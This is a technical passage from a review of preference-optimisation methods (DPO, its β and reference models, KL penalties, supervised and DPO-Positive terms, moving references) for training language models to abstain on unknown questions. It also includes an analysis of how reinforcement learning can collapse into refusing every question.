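Factual abstention should be less exposed to displacement, because its pairs set a refusal against an answer, and Razin and colleagues found that such mixed pairs tend to score lower on their similarity measure. However, two features of abstention data may increase the risk. The same refusal sentence is the chosen response on unknown questions and the rejected one on known questions, and their analysis shows that such conflicts lower a chosen response's probability further. They also found that the pairs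 most prone to displacement often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, as abstention pairs do when "I don't know" is chosen over a paragraph of wrong explanation. They did not test factual questions, so this evidence is indirect.

Song and colleagues argue that a fall in the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses can be desirable. If the best response is missing from the pair, a network that generalises well may make it more likely and both responses in the pair less likely. This argument is weaker for abstention, where the chosen response is usually the one the developer wants. It applies there only if the lost probability goes to another wording of the refusal or to a correct answer.

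### Pairs on which the reference prefers the wrong answer

A model that needs to learn to abstain usually guesses instead. Suppose the reference model declines a question it doesn't know the answer to 0.1% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 5.5% of the time. The wrong answer is 55 times as likely as the refusal, so Δ_ref is about −4.

Suppose also that β = 1 and training has raised the policy's margin from −4 to −2. The policy's margin is now 2 nats above the reference model's, so the weight of the pair has dropped from 0.5 to σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. But the wrong answer is still e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as abstaining. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. The training signal fades because the policy has improved on the reference model, even though it still ranks the wrong answer above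 abstaining.

With β = 0.1 the weight at the same point is σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.45, hardly less than at the start. How much the problem matters therefore depends on the product of β and the reference margin. The table gives the weight that remains when the policy has just made the two responses equally likely:

| Reference margin | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 nats | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
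| −20 nats | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| −100 nats | about 0 | about 0 | 0.27 |

A margin of a few nats is plausible between a short refusal and a short answer, and in that case only a large β causes a problem. The margin can be far larger for long responses, because their log-probabilities are sums over hundreds of tokens.

The loss is a poor measure of progress on such pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the loss at which the ranking flips depends on the reference model's margin, and that correcting even mild errors in the reference model requires a very low loss. In the example with β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and has to fall to 0.018 before abstention becomes as likely as the wrong answer.

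Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, observed the gap in trained models. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a large collection of general preference pairs. With β = 0.1, the policy improved on the reference model's margin for 72% of held-out pairs, but gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 49.5%. With β = 0.005, it gave the chosen response the higher probability in 70%.

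Yuan and colleagues' remedy replaces Δ_ref with max{0, Δ_ref}. Pairs that the reference model ranks correctly keep the ordinary DPO loss. For the other pairs, the reference margin becomes zero, and each pair keeps a substantial weight in training until the policy prefers the chosen response. In the worked example with β = 1, the weight rises from 0.12 to σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

In a controlled comparison with the same starting model (Llama-3-8B), data and settings, and β = 0.01, the change raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed GPT-4 model, the length-corrected win rate rose from 24.3% to 28.8%. The reported average relative gain over DPO across several models and benchmarks is 41.2%, but the version tested there also had a better reference model and an added margin. All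 these results come from general preference tasks and don't measure coverage or precision on questions the model may decline, so they are indirect evidence for abstention.

There is a reason to be careful about carrying the remedy over. A model that guesses will usually rank the known pairs correctly, because it prefers a correct answer to a refusal, and the unknown pairs wrongly. With margins of +4 and −4 and β = 1, the weights at the start of training are:

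| Loss | Correct answer over "I don't know" | "I don't know" over wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Yuan and colleagues' version | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| No reference model | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Ordinary DPO starts by giving equal weight to pairs that favour refusing and pairs that favour answering. Without the reference model, training would at first teach almost nothing but refusal, until the model began refusing questions it could answer and the weight of the pairs that favour answering rose. Yuan and colleagues' version falls between these two. At β = 0.1 the weights are much closer together, at 0.60 instead of 0.98 for pairs that favour refusing and 0.40 instead of 0.02 for pairs that favour answering.

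Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can amplify wrong labels when the reference model ranked the two responses correctly. The ten-out-of-ten labelling rule produces such cases, because it can pair a refusal with the only wrong answer in ten samples. Removing the reference model's preference for answering would then encourage over-refusal.

A developer can also change the reference model. Fine-tuning on refusals first, as Cheng and colleagues did, makes the refusal sentence more likely before DPO begins. Rafailov and colleagues similarly recommend training a reference model on the chosen responses when the model that generated the pairs is unavailable. Neither step is sure to remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model already trained on preferences ranked about 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs wrongly.

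### Choosing β and the reference model

The most systematic early study of these choices is the one by Liu and colleagues. They varied β for two 7-billion-parameter models, using each starting model as its own reference, and measured the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2:

| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
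| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for the same models, and performance fell quickly when β was reduced further. At small β, the probabilities of a few tokens changed enormously. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and outputs became longer. This could matter for abstention, because a refusal works only if the model stops after it.

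Liu and colleagues also removed the reference model while keeping the rest of the loss. They show that this amounts to rewarding randomness in the policy's output instead of closeness to an earlier model. With the best β for each method, the Mistral model scored 16.25 with the reference and 12.84 without it. Its outputs averaged 359 tokens with the reference and 745 without it. However, the version without a reference ranked 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 60% for the version with one, so ranking pairs well did not guarantee good responses.

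Stronger reference models helped only in some pairings with the model being trained. Mistral reached 20.25 when its reference was a better model from the same family, but only 15.37 with the much larger Llama 3 70B. Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2, improved to 11.17 with the Llama reference and fell to 7.85 with the Mistral one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained. The best β also rose to 1 with a suitable stronger reference, so a value tuned for one reference model may not suit another. These controlled comparisons used general instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about abstention.

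Later results make it harder to recommend a single value. *TrueBrief* (2026), which trains small models to summarise faithfully, tried values from 0.2 to 0.6 and chose 0.5, but faithfulness scores ranged only from 0.634 to 0.651.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains why β is an unreliable control on divergence. The gradient contains β as a factor, so lowering β also slows training down. If updates become negligible once the size of the gradient with respect to the margin falls below a tolerance τ, the policy's margin stops at

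Δ_θ − Δ_ref = (1/β) · ln(β/τ − 1).

For β below 2τ, the model stays at its starting point. The distance it moves from there peaks near β = 4.6τ and then declines as β increases. Kruzhilov found this pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but the model barely moved at the smallest values. AdamW, the optimiser that most developers use, rescales its steps and partly hides the effect. In Kruzhilov's experiment τ was about 0.0006, so the common β values of 0.01 to 0.1 lie beyond the peak, where a larger β does keep the model closer to the reference.

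The loss does not measure how far a model has moved from the reference model. Kruzhilov trained two models with nearly identical loss curves, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about three, and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 points. Dividing the loss by β separates β's effect on the shape of the loss from its effect on training speed. Comparisons of abstention at different values of β should therefore report the measured divergence, because a change in coverage could come from slower or faster learning.

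The double role of β may also explain why researchers describe it in opposite ways. In *SP²DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) associate a larger β with stronger updates and a smaller one with tighter anchoring to the reference model. They give each pair its own β between 0.03 and 0.3, based on other language models' estimates of the size and certainty of the quality difference between its two responses. They prove that this differs from weighting the pairs, because β also changes how soon a pair's gradient fades. The method scored higher than a single tuned β on two of four models in length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. It would allow one β for pairs that teach refusal and another for pairs that protect correct answers, but He and colleagues tested it only on general instructions.

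## Loss terms added to preference training

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, so training can lower the probability of both. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding terms to the loss, and some also update the reference model during training. Their experiments compare training with and without these changes on general tasks such as summarisation, mathematics and chat. None measures abstention, so even these controlled comparisons are only indirect evidence about precision and coverage.

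The unknown question from the previous section shows what each term does. On that question, the reference model abstains 10% of the time and gives the rejected wrong answer 60% of the time. DPO gives the same loss to Policy 1, which abstains half the time, and Policy 2, which almost never abstains.

### An explicit KL penalty

The most direct addition to the loss is γ · KL(π_θ‖π_ref), with a weight γ that developers can set separately from DPO's β. This KL is an average over the policy's own responses, so training has to generate fresh text. That takes more computation, but the term penalises divergence that DPO alone may not prevent. Song and colleagues showed that DPO can leave both reverse and forward KL very large.

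The penalty's gradient lowers the probability of responses that have become much more likely than they were under the reference model, and raises the probability of the others. As in reinforcement learning, this helps preserve correct answers to questions the model knows the answer to, but moves the policy back towards guessing when it doesn't know.

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so developers approximate the divergence in one of two ways. The first is to compare the two models' full next-token distributions at every position in a piece of text. This is exact at each position, but the result depends on where the text came from. For example, a comparison on the responses in a preference pair would detect a shift towards different opening words, but not a change that appears only after an opening the dataset lacks.

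The method that takes less compute uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy sampled. Let ℓ = ln(π_θ/π_ref) for a sample. Three common estimators are k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ²/2 and k3 = ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1. As before, the reference model answers with probability 0.9 and declines with probability 0.1, while the policy does each with probability 0.5. The last column gives the average slope with respect to the gate logit when the estimator is part of the loss. A negative slope means that training makes answering more likely.

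| | Sample answers | Sample declines | Average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 | −0.55 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 | −0.40 |
| Exact reverse KL | | | 0.51 | −0.55 |

k1 has the right average value but exerts no pull at all. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that it does give the correct gradient if developers subtract it from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. k2 has the wrong value and the right gradient. k3 has the right value, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that its gradient is that of forward KL, a difference that matters most when a policy has almost stopped answering. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, and notes that k2's gradient is unbiased only on samples from the current policy.

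The choice of KL estimator can decide whether training works. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a run with the k1 estimator in which the estimated divergence fell sharply below zero, though a true divergence cannot be negative, and the gradients grew out of control. Two experiments described as using "a KL penalty" may therefore have applied quite different penalties.

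Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) tested such penalties before DPO, in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. They generated several candidate summaries with a fine-tuned model, then trained it to rank them by similarity to a human-written summary. They regularised either with a supervised term on the human text or with an exact per-token KL along that text. Average word overlap with the human summaries improved by 4.06% with the supervised term, 4.09% with KL and 3.48% with neither, so about 85% of the gain remained without regularisation. On one of the four datasets, the reported scores with KL and without regularisation are identical, which may be a copying error.

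### Imitating a baseline model

A supervised term can hold a policy near another model without computing a divergence. Developers sample responses from a baseline model π_base and add

α · E_{y∼π_base}[−ln π_θ(y|x)]

to the loss. Its gradient raises the probability of each sampled response, whether or not the response is correct. To see how this relates to a divergence, add and subtract the baseline's own log-probability:

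−E_base[ln π_θ] = E_base[ln(π_base/π_θ)] − E_base[ln π_base] = KL(π_base‖π_θ) + H(π_base).

Training does not change H, the entropy of the baseline, so if the baseline is the reference model, the supervised term is forward KL plus a constant. In the two-outcome example, the term equals 0.693, the sum of 0.368 for forward KL and 0.325 for the entropy. The identity holds for an average over the baseline's responses. One saved response per question gives a noisy estimate of that average, and after many passes over the data the policy may memorise that response.

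This term prevents the loss of probability that separates Policy 2 from Policy 1. Suppose training can set the probability of every response freely. The DPO gradient then acts only on the scores of the two responses in the pair, while the supervised gradient on any response is proportional to π_θ − π_ref. For every response outside the pair, the two probabilities must therefore be equal at the optimum. With β = 0.1, the unknown question ends up as follows:

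| Weight α | Abstains | Rejected wrong answer | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 70% | almost 0% | 30% |

A large weight on the penalty nearly prevents the model from learning to abstain. Even a small weight leaves the other 30% of responses unchanged, and on an unknown question many of those will also be wrong. On a known question, the penalty preserves both the reference model's correct answers and its occasional errors.

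*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives a related guarantee for a version of DPO derived from forward KL. This guarantee also fits abstention poorly, because it assumes that the ratio of reference to policy probability stays above some positive number. If training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.1% to 90%, that ratio falls to about 0.001.

### The theory behind the supervised term

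Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive the same loss in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* and call the method Regularized Preference Optimization. They worry that a reward learned from preference pairs may be badly wrong for responses that rarely appear in those pairs. For instance, if the pairs compare only flat refusals with confident errors, the estimated reward for vague half-answers is unreliable, and a policy might start giving them because that estimate happens to be high.

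Their remedy is to choose the policy that does best against a hostile reward function:

max_π min_r { η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)) + L_pairs(r) }.

L_pairs measures how badly the reward r fits the preference data, and η sets the weight of the other terms. The minimisation finds a reward function that gives the policy a low reward relative to the baseline. A false reward raises L_pairs where there are many preference pairs, but where there are none, the reward can fall without raising L_pairs, so the policy gains nothing by moving there. The objective subtracts the baseline's reward because preferences only provide information about differences in reward.

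Three steps turn this into a practical loss:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy π_r has the exponential form derived earlier, and the inner maximum equals β · ln Z. What remains is η · (β · ln Z − E_base[r]) + L_pairs(r).
3. Substitute r = β · ln(π_r/π_ref) + β · ln Z. The terms in ln Z cancel, leaving −ηβ · E_base[ln π_r] plus a constant, while L_pairs becomes the DPO loss.

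The result is DPO plus a supervised term with weight α = ηβ. Liu, Lu and colleagues point out that β only scales the DPO gradient for a given pair, whereas the supervised term also changes its direction. They prove that with N pairs, the policy's average true reward falls short of a comparison policy's by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward lies between 0 and R and belongs to the set of rewards under consideration.
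- The pairs are informative about the reward difference between the comparison policy and the baseline. They need not cover bad responses that neither produces.
- The set of rewards is compact, has limited complexity and satisfies a convexity condition that permits the swap in step 1.

Abstention data fit the first assumption poorly because their deterministic preferences imply unbounded rewards. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 14 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5, so the guarantee soon becomes useless as preferences approach certainty. The second assumption is easier to meet, since a developer can build pairs from the model's own guesses. For new questions, the bound also grows with the mismatch between the test and training distributions, and it does not cover types of question that were absent from training.

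The theory also implies that the supervised term should be weak when data are plentiful. It sets both η and β in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs, so their product shrinks like 1/N. With 60,000 pairs, β would be about 0.004.

### Imitating the chosen response

In their experiments, Liu, Lu and colleagues use the chosen responses in the dataset instead of samples from a separate baseline model. Their theory allows this because the preference pairs cover the chosen responses. However, the term then pulls the trained model towards the training data, and towards the reference model only if that model generated the chosen responses.

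In abstention pairs, the chosen response to a known question is often one of the model's own correct answers. If these answers come from the reference model, the target is the reference model's distribution with its errors removed. When the reference model is right 90% of the time, the target's reverse KL from it is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1 nats. On an unknown question, the target is a fixed refusal sentence. If the reference model produces that sentence one time in a thousand, the reverse KL is −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9 nats. The same loss term therefore preserves the model's behaviour on known questions and changes it drastically on unknown ones. This is useful until refusals spread to questions the model could answer.

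Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use the form

−α · ln π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w|,

where |y_w| is the length of the chosen response in tokens. The gradient raises the probability of every token in that response. Unlike the DPO gradient, it keeps pulling after the policy ranks the pair correctly, and fades only as the chosen response approaches certainty. Dividing by length gives each token of a 5-token refusal 40 times the weight of a token in a 200-token answer. Without the division, long answers would dominate.

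The abbreviation RPO can mean either method. Liu, Lu and colleagues use it for Regularized Preference Optimization, while Pang and colleagues call their method Iterative RPO, where the R stands for "reasoning". Some later work merges the two. For example, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthetic Data Strategies for Domain-Specific Generative Retrieval*, cite Pang and colleagues for "Regularized Preference Optimization". Readers therefore can't tell from a report that a model "used RPO" whose responses the supervised term imitated, or whether the developers divided by length.

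Pang and colleagues report the largest benefit. They used Llama 2 70B to sample 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. One round of training on the same pairs raised accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1% with the supervised term (α = 1) and to 61.8% without it. Supervised training on the chosen solutions alone reached 65.2%, so neither part of the loss accounts for the full gain alone. The log-probability of the chosen solutions rose during training with the term and fell without it. Nearly all the chosen solutions came from the reference model, with human-written ones added so that every problem had at least one correct solution.

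Liu, Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on general chat, with η = 0.005 and the other settings fixed. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for a Mistral-based model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for one based on Google's open model Gemma. GPT-4 preferred the regularised models to the DPO ones in 56% and 54% of comparisons on held-out prompts, respectively. Each model was tested on only 150 prompts, so results this close to 50% could easily be chance.

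### A floor under the chosen response

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced with their Smaug models in 2024, intervenes only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the idea to pairs whose responses differ by only a few edits, on which DPO can lose accuracy. The loss subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid:

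L = −ln σ(β · [Δ_θ − Δ_ref − ρ · max{0, ln(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_w|x))}]).

Above the floor, the loss is ordinary DPO. Below it, the gradient pushes the chosen response up 1 + ρ times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 5, Policy 1 keeps its DPO loss of 0.54 because it abstains more often than the reference model. Policy 2's loss rises to 1.43 because its abstention rate has fallen from 10% to 0.5%.

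DPO-Positive penalises the model when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, so its protection is uneven. If the reference model answers a known question correctly 70% of the time, the penalty starts as soon as the probability of the correct answer drops below 70%. If it abstains on an unknown question one time in a thousand, the penalty applies only when the abstention rate is below 0.1%. DPO-Positive should therefore do more to preserve correct answers than to teach abstention.

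### Keeping the pair's total probability

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, penalise any change in the combined probability of the two responses. In its simplest form the term is

κ · (ln[(π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)) / (π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x))])².

The gradient raises the probability of both responses if their total has fallen and lowers both if it has risen. Because the term depends only on the total, it keeps probability within the pair but does not oppose a shift from a wrong answer to a refusal. In the running example, the total is 70%, and DPO can move all of it to abstention, however large κ is.

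The version they tested replaces each probability π(y|x) with π(y|x)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because the probability of a response with hundreds of tokens is extremely small. They also divide by length in the DPO part. The sum is no longer a real probability, and the term conserves the pair's total only approximately. It still separates the two policies, since with two five-token responses the penalty is 0.0005κ for Policy 1 and 0.89κ for Policy 2. The least likely tokens dominate the penalty's gradient, and Im and colleagues found that a few such tokens account for much of the probability that DPO removes from a response.

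They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change in points on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reasoning:

| | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 (−2.8) | 21.7 (−3.3) | 9.0 (−1.6) |
| DPO + supervised term | 20.1 (+3.9) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 2.7 (−4.9) |
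| DPO-Positive | 18.2 (+0.8) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 4.4 (+1.3) |
| Im and colleagues' term | 25.5 (−1.0) | 25.0 (+3.0) | 9.9 (+0.7) |

Of these results, the test scores come closest to measuring the overall correctness of a model that may abstain. DPO lowered them for all three models. DPO-Positive raised them slightly but did not improve the win rate, as one would expect of models that had barely diverged from the reference model.

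The poor win rates with the supervised term seem to contradict the gains that Pang and colleagues and Liu, Lu and colleagues reported. The source of the chosen responses may explain part of the conflict. Pang and colleagues' model imitated its own correct solutions, while UltraFeedback contains responses from many other models, some weaker than Llama 3.1. Liu, Lu and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, but they gave the supervised term a very small weight and started from a weaker model. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because Im and colleagues report the Llama model's AlpacaEval 1 win rate with the supervised term as 76.4% in one table and 93.5% in another.

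A cleaner test of the paper's own term compares the same length-normalised DPO loss with κ = 0 and a positive κ. With the positive κ, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 20.2% to 22.1% for Mistral, from 28.5% to 29.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 8.0% for OLMo. These gains are smaller than the unexplained differences between this ablation and the main results, where the regularised Llama model scores 25.0% instead of 29.4%.

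The exact weight, κ, mattered little. Raising it from 0.025 to 0.1, with the other settings retuned each time, reduced the average margin between chosen and rejected responses by 8 to 11%. The share of pairs ranked correctly changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### A reference model that moves

The last approach changes the reference model instead of adding a term to the loss. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) either copy the policy's weights into the reference model every few hundred steps or blend in a fraction of them at every step. No gradient flows through the update.

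Copying the policy into the reference model resets each pair's weight in the DPO gradient to 0.5. In the earlier example of premature satisfaction, the pair's weight had dropped to 0.12 while the wrong answer was still more likely than abstaining, so the reset lets the model keep learning to abstain. Gorbatovski and colleagues give a similar reason for their method, suggesting that as margins grow, the loss surface flattens, and a policy that has started to lose probability on the chosen responses can no longer easily recover.

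With Llama 3 8B, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 18.2% for DPO with a fixed reference, 27.3% with blending and 27.7% with copying. Updating the reference too often made results worse. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, copying every 512 steps won 47% of GPT-4 comparisons against the fixed reference and lost 42%, while copying every 64 steps won 30% and lost 60%.

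Updating the reference during training ties the policy less closely to the original model. Suppose each round of reinforcement learning reaches the optimal policy, which then becomes the next reference. If the rewards stay the same, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π_ref · exp(k · r/β), where π_ref is the original reference model, which is the same result as a single round with a penalty of β/k. For the gate with v₀ = 2, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the threshold for answering is 0 after one round and 0.4 after five. A moving reference can thus allow training to undo an inherited habit of guessing, but it gives equally little protection to correct answers if training has begun to make them less likely. *EMA Policy Gradient* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, using a moving average of the policy as the reference.

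Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, penalise divergence from both the previous round's model, with weight ω, and the original model, with weight 1 − ω. For reverse KL, this equals, up to a constant, a single penalty with a reference proportional to π_prev^ω · π_orig^(1−ω). If every round reaches its optimum and the rewards stay the same, the policy converges to the one that a single round with a penalty of (1 − ω)β would produce, rather than drifting without limit. For ω = 0.95, that penalty is a twentieth of β.

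In the DPO loss, however, this mixture only replaces Δ_ref with a weighted average of two margins, so it cannot stop probability from shifting from the two responses in the pair to other responses. In Alami and colleagues' experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, values of ω below 0.8 kept the policy so close to the original that it barely improved.

Pang and colleagues also replace the reference model after each round. Their model's GSM8K accuracy was 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after rounds one to four, while a single round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%. Each new round also used new pairs and a new starting point, so the gain can't be attributed to the change of reference model alone.

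### The terms compared

The table below shows the probabilities each term would produce if its weight were small, training ran to convergence and the probabilities could change freely. The unknown question is the running example. On the known question, the reference model answers correctly 70% of the time, abstains 5% of the time and gives other responses 25% of the time. In every row, the rejected response disappears. Reverse KL redistributes the rejected response's probability among the remaining responses in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model, which is why it produces so little abstention. The supervised term on the reference model's responses and the term for the pair's total both keep that probability within the pair. The numbers are calculated, and a real network's shared weights would change them.

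| Change to DPO | Text it uses | Direction of its pull | Known question: correct | Unknown question: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both responses in the pair | Widens the gap between them | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Reverse KL penalty | Policy's own samples | Towards the reference model, including its guesses | 74% | 25% |
| Supervised term, reference model's responses | Reference model's samples | Towards the reference model, including its guesses | 75% | 70% |
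| Supervised term, chosen response | Chosen response | Towards the correct answer or the refusal | 100% | 100% |
| DPO-Positive | Both responses in the pair | Raises the chosen response if it is below its reference probability | 70–100% | 10–100% |
| Pair's total probability (without length division) | Both responses in the pair | Restores the total, not the split | 75% | 70% |
| Moving reference | Both responses in the pair | Renews the push to widen the gap | Undetermined | Undetermined |

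## How training can end in refusing everything despite the penalty

Che and colleagues prove that in reinforcement learning with reverse KL, the usual penalty on divergence, a model that answers most questions can still drift towards refusing all of them, including ones it would get right. The penalty should discourage this shift, but both it and the reward lose their effect once answers become rare, so the model can keep refusing for thousands of training steps.

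### Why the reward and the penalty fade together

Let a = σ(v) be the probability that the model answers a question, and a₀ = σ(v₀) the same probability for the reference model. If the content of answers and refusals stays the same, reverse KL is

a · ln(a/a₀) + (1 − a) · ln[(1 − a)/(1 − a₀)].

Its derivative with respect to a is ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[a₀/(1 − a₀)]. Both terms are log-odds, so the difference is v − v₀. The derivative of a with respect to v is σ′(v) = a(1 − a), and the chain rule gives

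d KL/dv = σ′(v) · (v − v₀).

The average reward is a · m(q), where m(q) = (1 + λ)q − λ is the expected score for answering. Its slope with respect to v is σ′(v) · m(q), which contains the same factor, σ′(v). This factor is 0.105 at v = 2, where the model answers 88% of the time. It falls to 0.018 at v = −4, where the model answers 1.8% of the time, and to 0.000045 at v = −10, where it answers once in 22,000 attempts.

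Both slopes shrink because the reward and reverse KL are averages over the policy's own responses. If almost none of those responses are answers, a small change in the gate hardly changes either average.

If every question had its own gate, this would only slow training, because the factor does not affect the optimal gate logit derived earlier. With a weak penalty, the gate of a question worth answering would also stay open, because only training on other questions can close it.

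### The conditions for collapse

Che and colleagues identify three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the class of models they analyse:

- Answering every question loses points on average. This happens when the average chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The questions share a bounded readout. The model computes every gate logit with the same few parameters, from a score that cannot go beyond fixed limits.
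- Abstention is an action during training. A declined question earns 0 and gives no information about whether the answer would have been right.

Suppose λ = 4.5 and the model's answers are right 25% of the time on 80% of the questions and 95% of the time on the other 20%. An answer earns −3.125 points on average in the first group and +0.725 in the second. The best policy answers only the second group and averages 0.145 points per question, while answering everything averages −2.355.

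In the extreme case, one logit v sets the answer rate for all the questions. The reward then pushes v down with a force of 2.355 · σ′(v), however low v is. Once v is well below zero, σ′(v) is almost equal to eᵛ, so without a penalty v follows dv/dt = −2.355 · eᵛ, where t is training time. The solution is e⁻ᵛ ≈ 2.355t. The answer rate is therefore about 1/(2.355t) and the average reward about −1/t.

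The average reward in this run climbs from −2.07 towards zero, which would look like progress to a developer, but it stays below the 0.145 points that selective answering would earn. The developer could tell only from the coverage figure that the model has stopped answering.

The main theorem in Che and colleagues' paper covers a less extreme case, where the gate logit is v = c₀ + c₄φ. The score φ lies between 0 and 1 and carries some information about which questions the model can answer. Under several further conditions, which a developer can check from training logs, the average loss still shrinks at least as fast as 1/t but no faster than 1/(t · log² t). The model could stop refusing everything if c₄ became large enough to separate the two groups of questions. But the gradient for c₄ also contains σ′(v), so c₄ grows only logarithmically with training time.

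Training with a reverse KL penalty can still end in total refusal, because the divergence from the reference model is finite. Refusing everything gives a divergence of ln(1/0.12) ≈ 2.1 nats if the reference model answers 88% of questions, and 6.9 nats if it answers 99.9%. In the worked example, with β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.11 points, much less than the 2.07 points the model gains by refusing everything.

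Che and colleagues tested the conditions in a simulation with equal numbers of questions that the model gets right 90% and 20% of the time. The table gives the coverage of the trained models when each takes its more probable option, with λ = 4.5, β = 0.001 and a moderately informative score:

| | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Ideal policy | 25.9% |
| Separate gate for each question, reverse KL | 25.9% |
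| Shared bounded gate, reverse KL | 0% |
| Shared bounded gate, penalty on changes to the weights | 23.4% |

The last two rows compare reference terms under controlled conditions, although only in a simulation. A penalty on the squared change in the weights does not contain σ′(v), so it keeps pulling the model toward the reference when answers are rare. Even with this penalty, the model answered nothing when the score carried little information, although the ideal coverage was 3.5%. The collapse also disappeared when the simulation used an unbounded score. It disappeared when λ was 1 as well, because the average chance of being right (55%) was then above the 50% threshold.

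The model eventually stopped preferring refusal on every question, but at β = 0.001 this took about 33,000 units of training time, whereas the average reward became positive after about 11,500. Changing β had little effect. The average reward became positive at about 8,700 units with β = 0.01 and 11,800 with β = 0.0001.

Losing points on average may not be enough to cause collapse if the model improves during training. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment with grade-school mathematics, answering everything lost points at the start if λ was above 2.3. Both runs with λ at about 9 collapsed, but a run at about 2.9 kept answering. They describe such cases as a race, in which the model keeps answering if its success rate passes the threshold before its attempts die out. They confirmed this explanation on a logic task by comparing normal training with training in which rewards were given at random,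 but did not run that comparison for abstention.

Results on the same logic task suggest a remedy. Models trained first with a high reward for checkable answers, and then with the intended lower reward, gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small λ and raise it once the model has become more accurate.

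### Why the direction of the divergence matters

The slope of forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), with respect to the gate logit is a − a₀. It has no factor of σ′(v), and it approaches −a₀ instead of vanishing as the answer rate approaches zero. The table compares the forces on the shared gate in the worked example, with v₀ = 2 and β = 0.05. Positive forces push towards answering.

| Gate logit | Share answered | Reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
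|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | −0.247 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 1.8% | −0.042 | +0.005 | +0.043 |
| −10 | 0.005% | −0.0001 | +0.00003 | +0.044 |

With forward KL, the answer rate stops falling at about 1.9%. With reverse KL, it stops only at v ≈ −45, where the model answers fewer than one in 10¹⁹ questions. Forward KL keeps pushing the model towards answering, however rarely it answers, because 88% of the reference model's responses are answers.

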